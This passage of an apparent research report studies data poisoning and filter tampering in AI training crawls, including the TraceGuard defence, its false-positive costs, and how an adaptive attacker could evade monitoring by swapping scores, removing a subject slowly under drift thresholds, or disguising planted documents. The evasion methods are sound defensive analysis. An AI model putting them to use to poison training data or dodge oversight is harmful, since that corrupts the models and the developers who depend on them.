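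A page without copies can still be compared with other pages on the same website, but these are a rougher guide. Ostendorff found that the proportion of good pages among three sampled from a site had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the proportion among the rest. Sampling five pages raised it to 0.57. If half the variation in scores is within sites, a page typically differs from its site's average by 0.7 of the overall standard deviation. Among 10 billion pages, hundreds of thousands would look extraordinary by chance, so a single odd page is weak evidence of tampering, though a phrase shared by many odd pages would be stronger evidence.

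### Ranking documents on several features

A document might also have a normal quality score but look strange by every other measure. The nearest published method is *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which looks for planted examples in collections of image-text pairs. Its premise is that an attacker can make each planted example look ordinary but still needs them all to push a model in the same direction, which should leave a pattern across the collection.

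TraceGuard calculates six features for each example. Several measure the mismatch between its image and text. TraceGuard finds the ten examples with the most similar images and checks whether their texts are similar too, then does the same starting from the text. Other features measure how often a phrase recurs and whether deleting it makes the text fit the image's neighbours better. TraceGuard turns the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the most suspicious 10%. It then looks for a group of examples that rank as suspicious in several of the rankings.

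Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of planted examples and 5.4% of clean ones. The best of the three other filters tested removed 46.9% of planted examples and 23.0% of clean ones. These are good results for the collections in the study, but planted documents can make up a much smaller share of a web crawl. If 250 of 10 billion documents were planted, the same rates would discard 540 million clean documents to catch about 246 planted ones. About one in 2.2 million flagged documents would be planted, compared with one in 40 million in the whole crawl.

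The method may not catch even those. When Li and colleagues varied the number of planted examples in one attack, TraceGuard found none at any of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, although it removed a tenth of the data each time. It also removed 5–10% of the data in collections with no planted examples, and 20% of a clean mixture from several sources. A web crawl mixes data from millions of sources. In another attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the planted examples, yet the trained model obeyed the attacker slightly more often than before (94.0% against 93.1%).

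Applying the idea to a text filter requires different features. One candidate is the gap between a document's quality score and the average score of the k documents with the most similar embeddings:

g(x) = s(x) − (1/k) × (s(x_1) + … + s(x_k)).

A planted page that scores highly among poor pages would have a large gap. k should be well over 250, or a group of similar planted pages might be one another's neighbours and hide the gap. If the tampering removes pages on a targeted subject, the gap would be small in the middle of that subject, where the neighbours' scores have also been lowered, and large only at its edges. This too is inference. Filters that haven't been tampered with also give many documents conflicting ranks, as the two public filters compared in *Nemotron-CC* did.

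### An adversary who knows the monitoring

None of the tests on the whole crawl would catch an attacker who expected them. The attacker could swap the scores of the targeted documents with those of an equal number of others, which would leave the histogram exactly the same. The share of documents kept would not change, D would be zero, and no extra scores would bunch at the threshold. With billions of documents to choose from, the attacker could easily do this without making any single score abnormal.

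An attacker has less room to hide tampering within a slice of the data, such as the documents on one subject. If the filter removes every document on a subject, the share kept on that subject falls to zero, whatever the documents' scores. The attacker can keep those scores normal for the web as a whole, but cannot keep them normal for the subject and still remove the documents. The tampering is most likely to go unnoticed if nobody examines that slice.

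The attacker could also remove the subject slowly. Lowering the share kept by one percentage point per crawl would stay under the 1.4% threshold, but at the average spacing of past crawls, going from 75% to zero would take about eight years. If the developer had learned to ignore changes of up to five points because of drift, the attacker could do it in about 20 months. Comparing each crawl with both the previous one and a much older one would expose the trend. The comparison with the older crawl would also include years of drift, so the developer should check whether similar subjects had declined by as much.

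Planted documents are easier to disguise, though the disguise sometimes weakens the attack. Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. One attack changed both images and wording, which cut the share of planted examples TraceGuard found from 100% to 1%, but also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. Another used two alternative wordings, which cut the share found from 100% to 13% without weakening the undefended attack. After filtering, this attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with under 2% for the original version.
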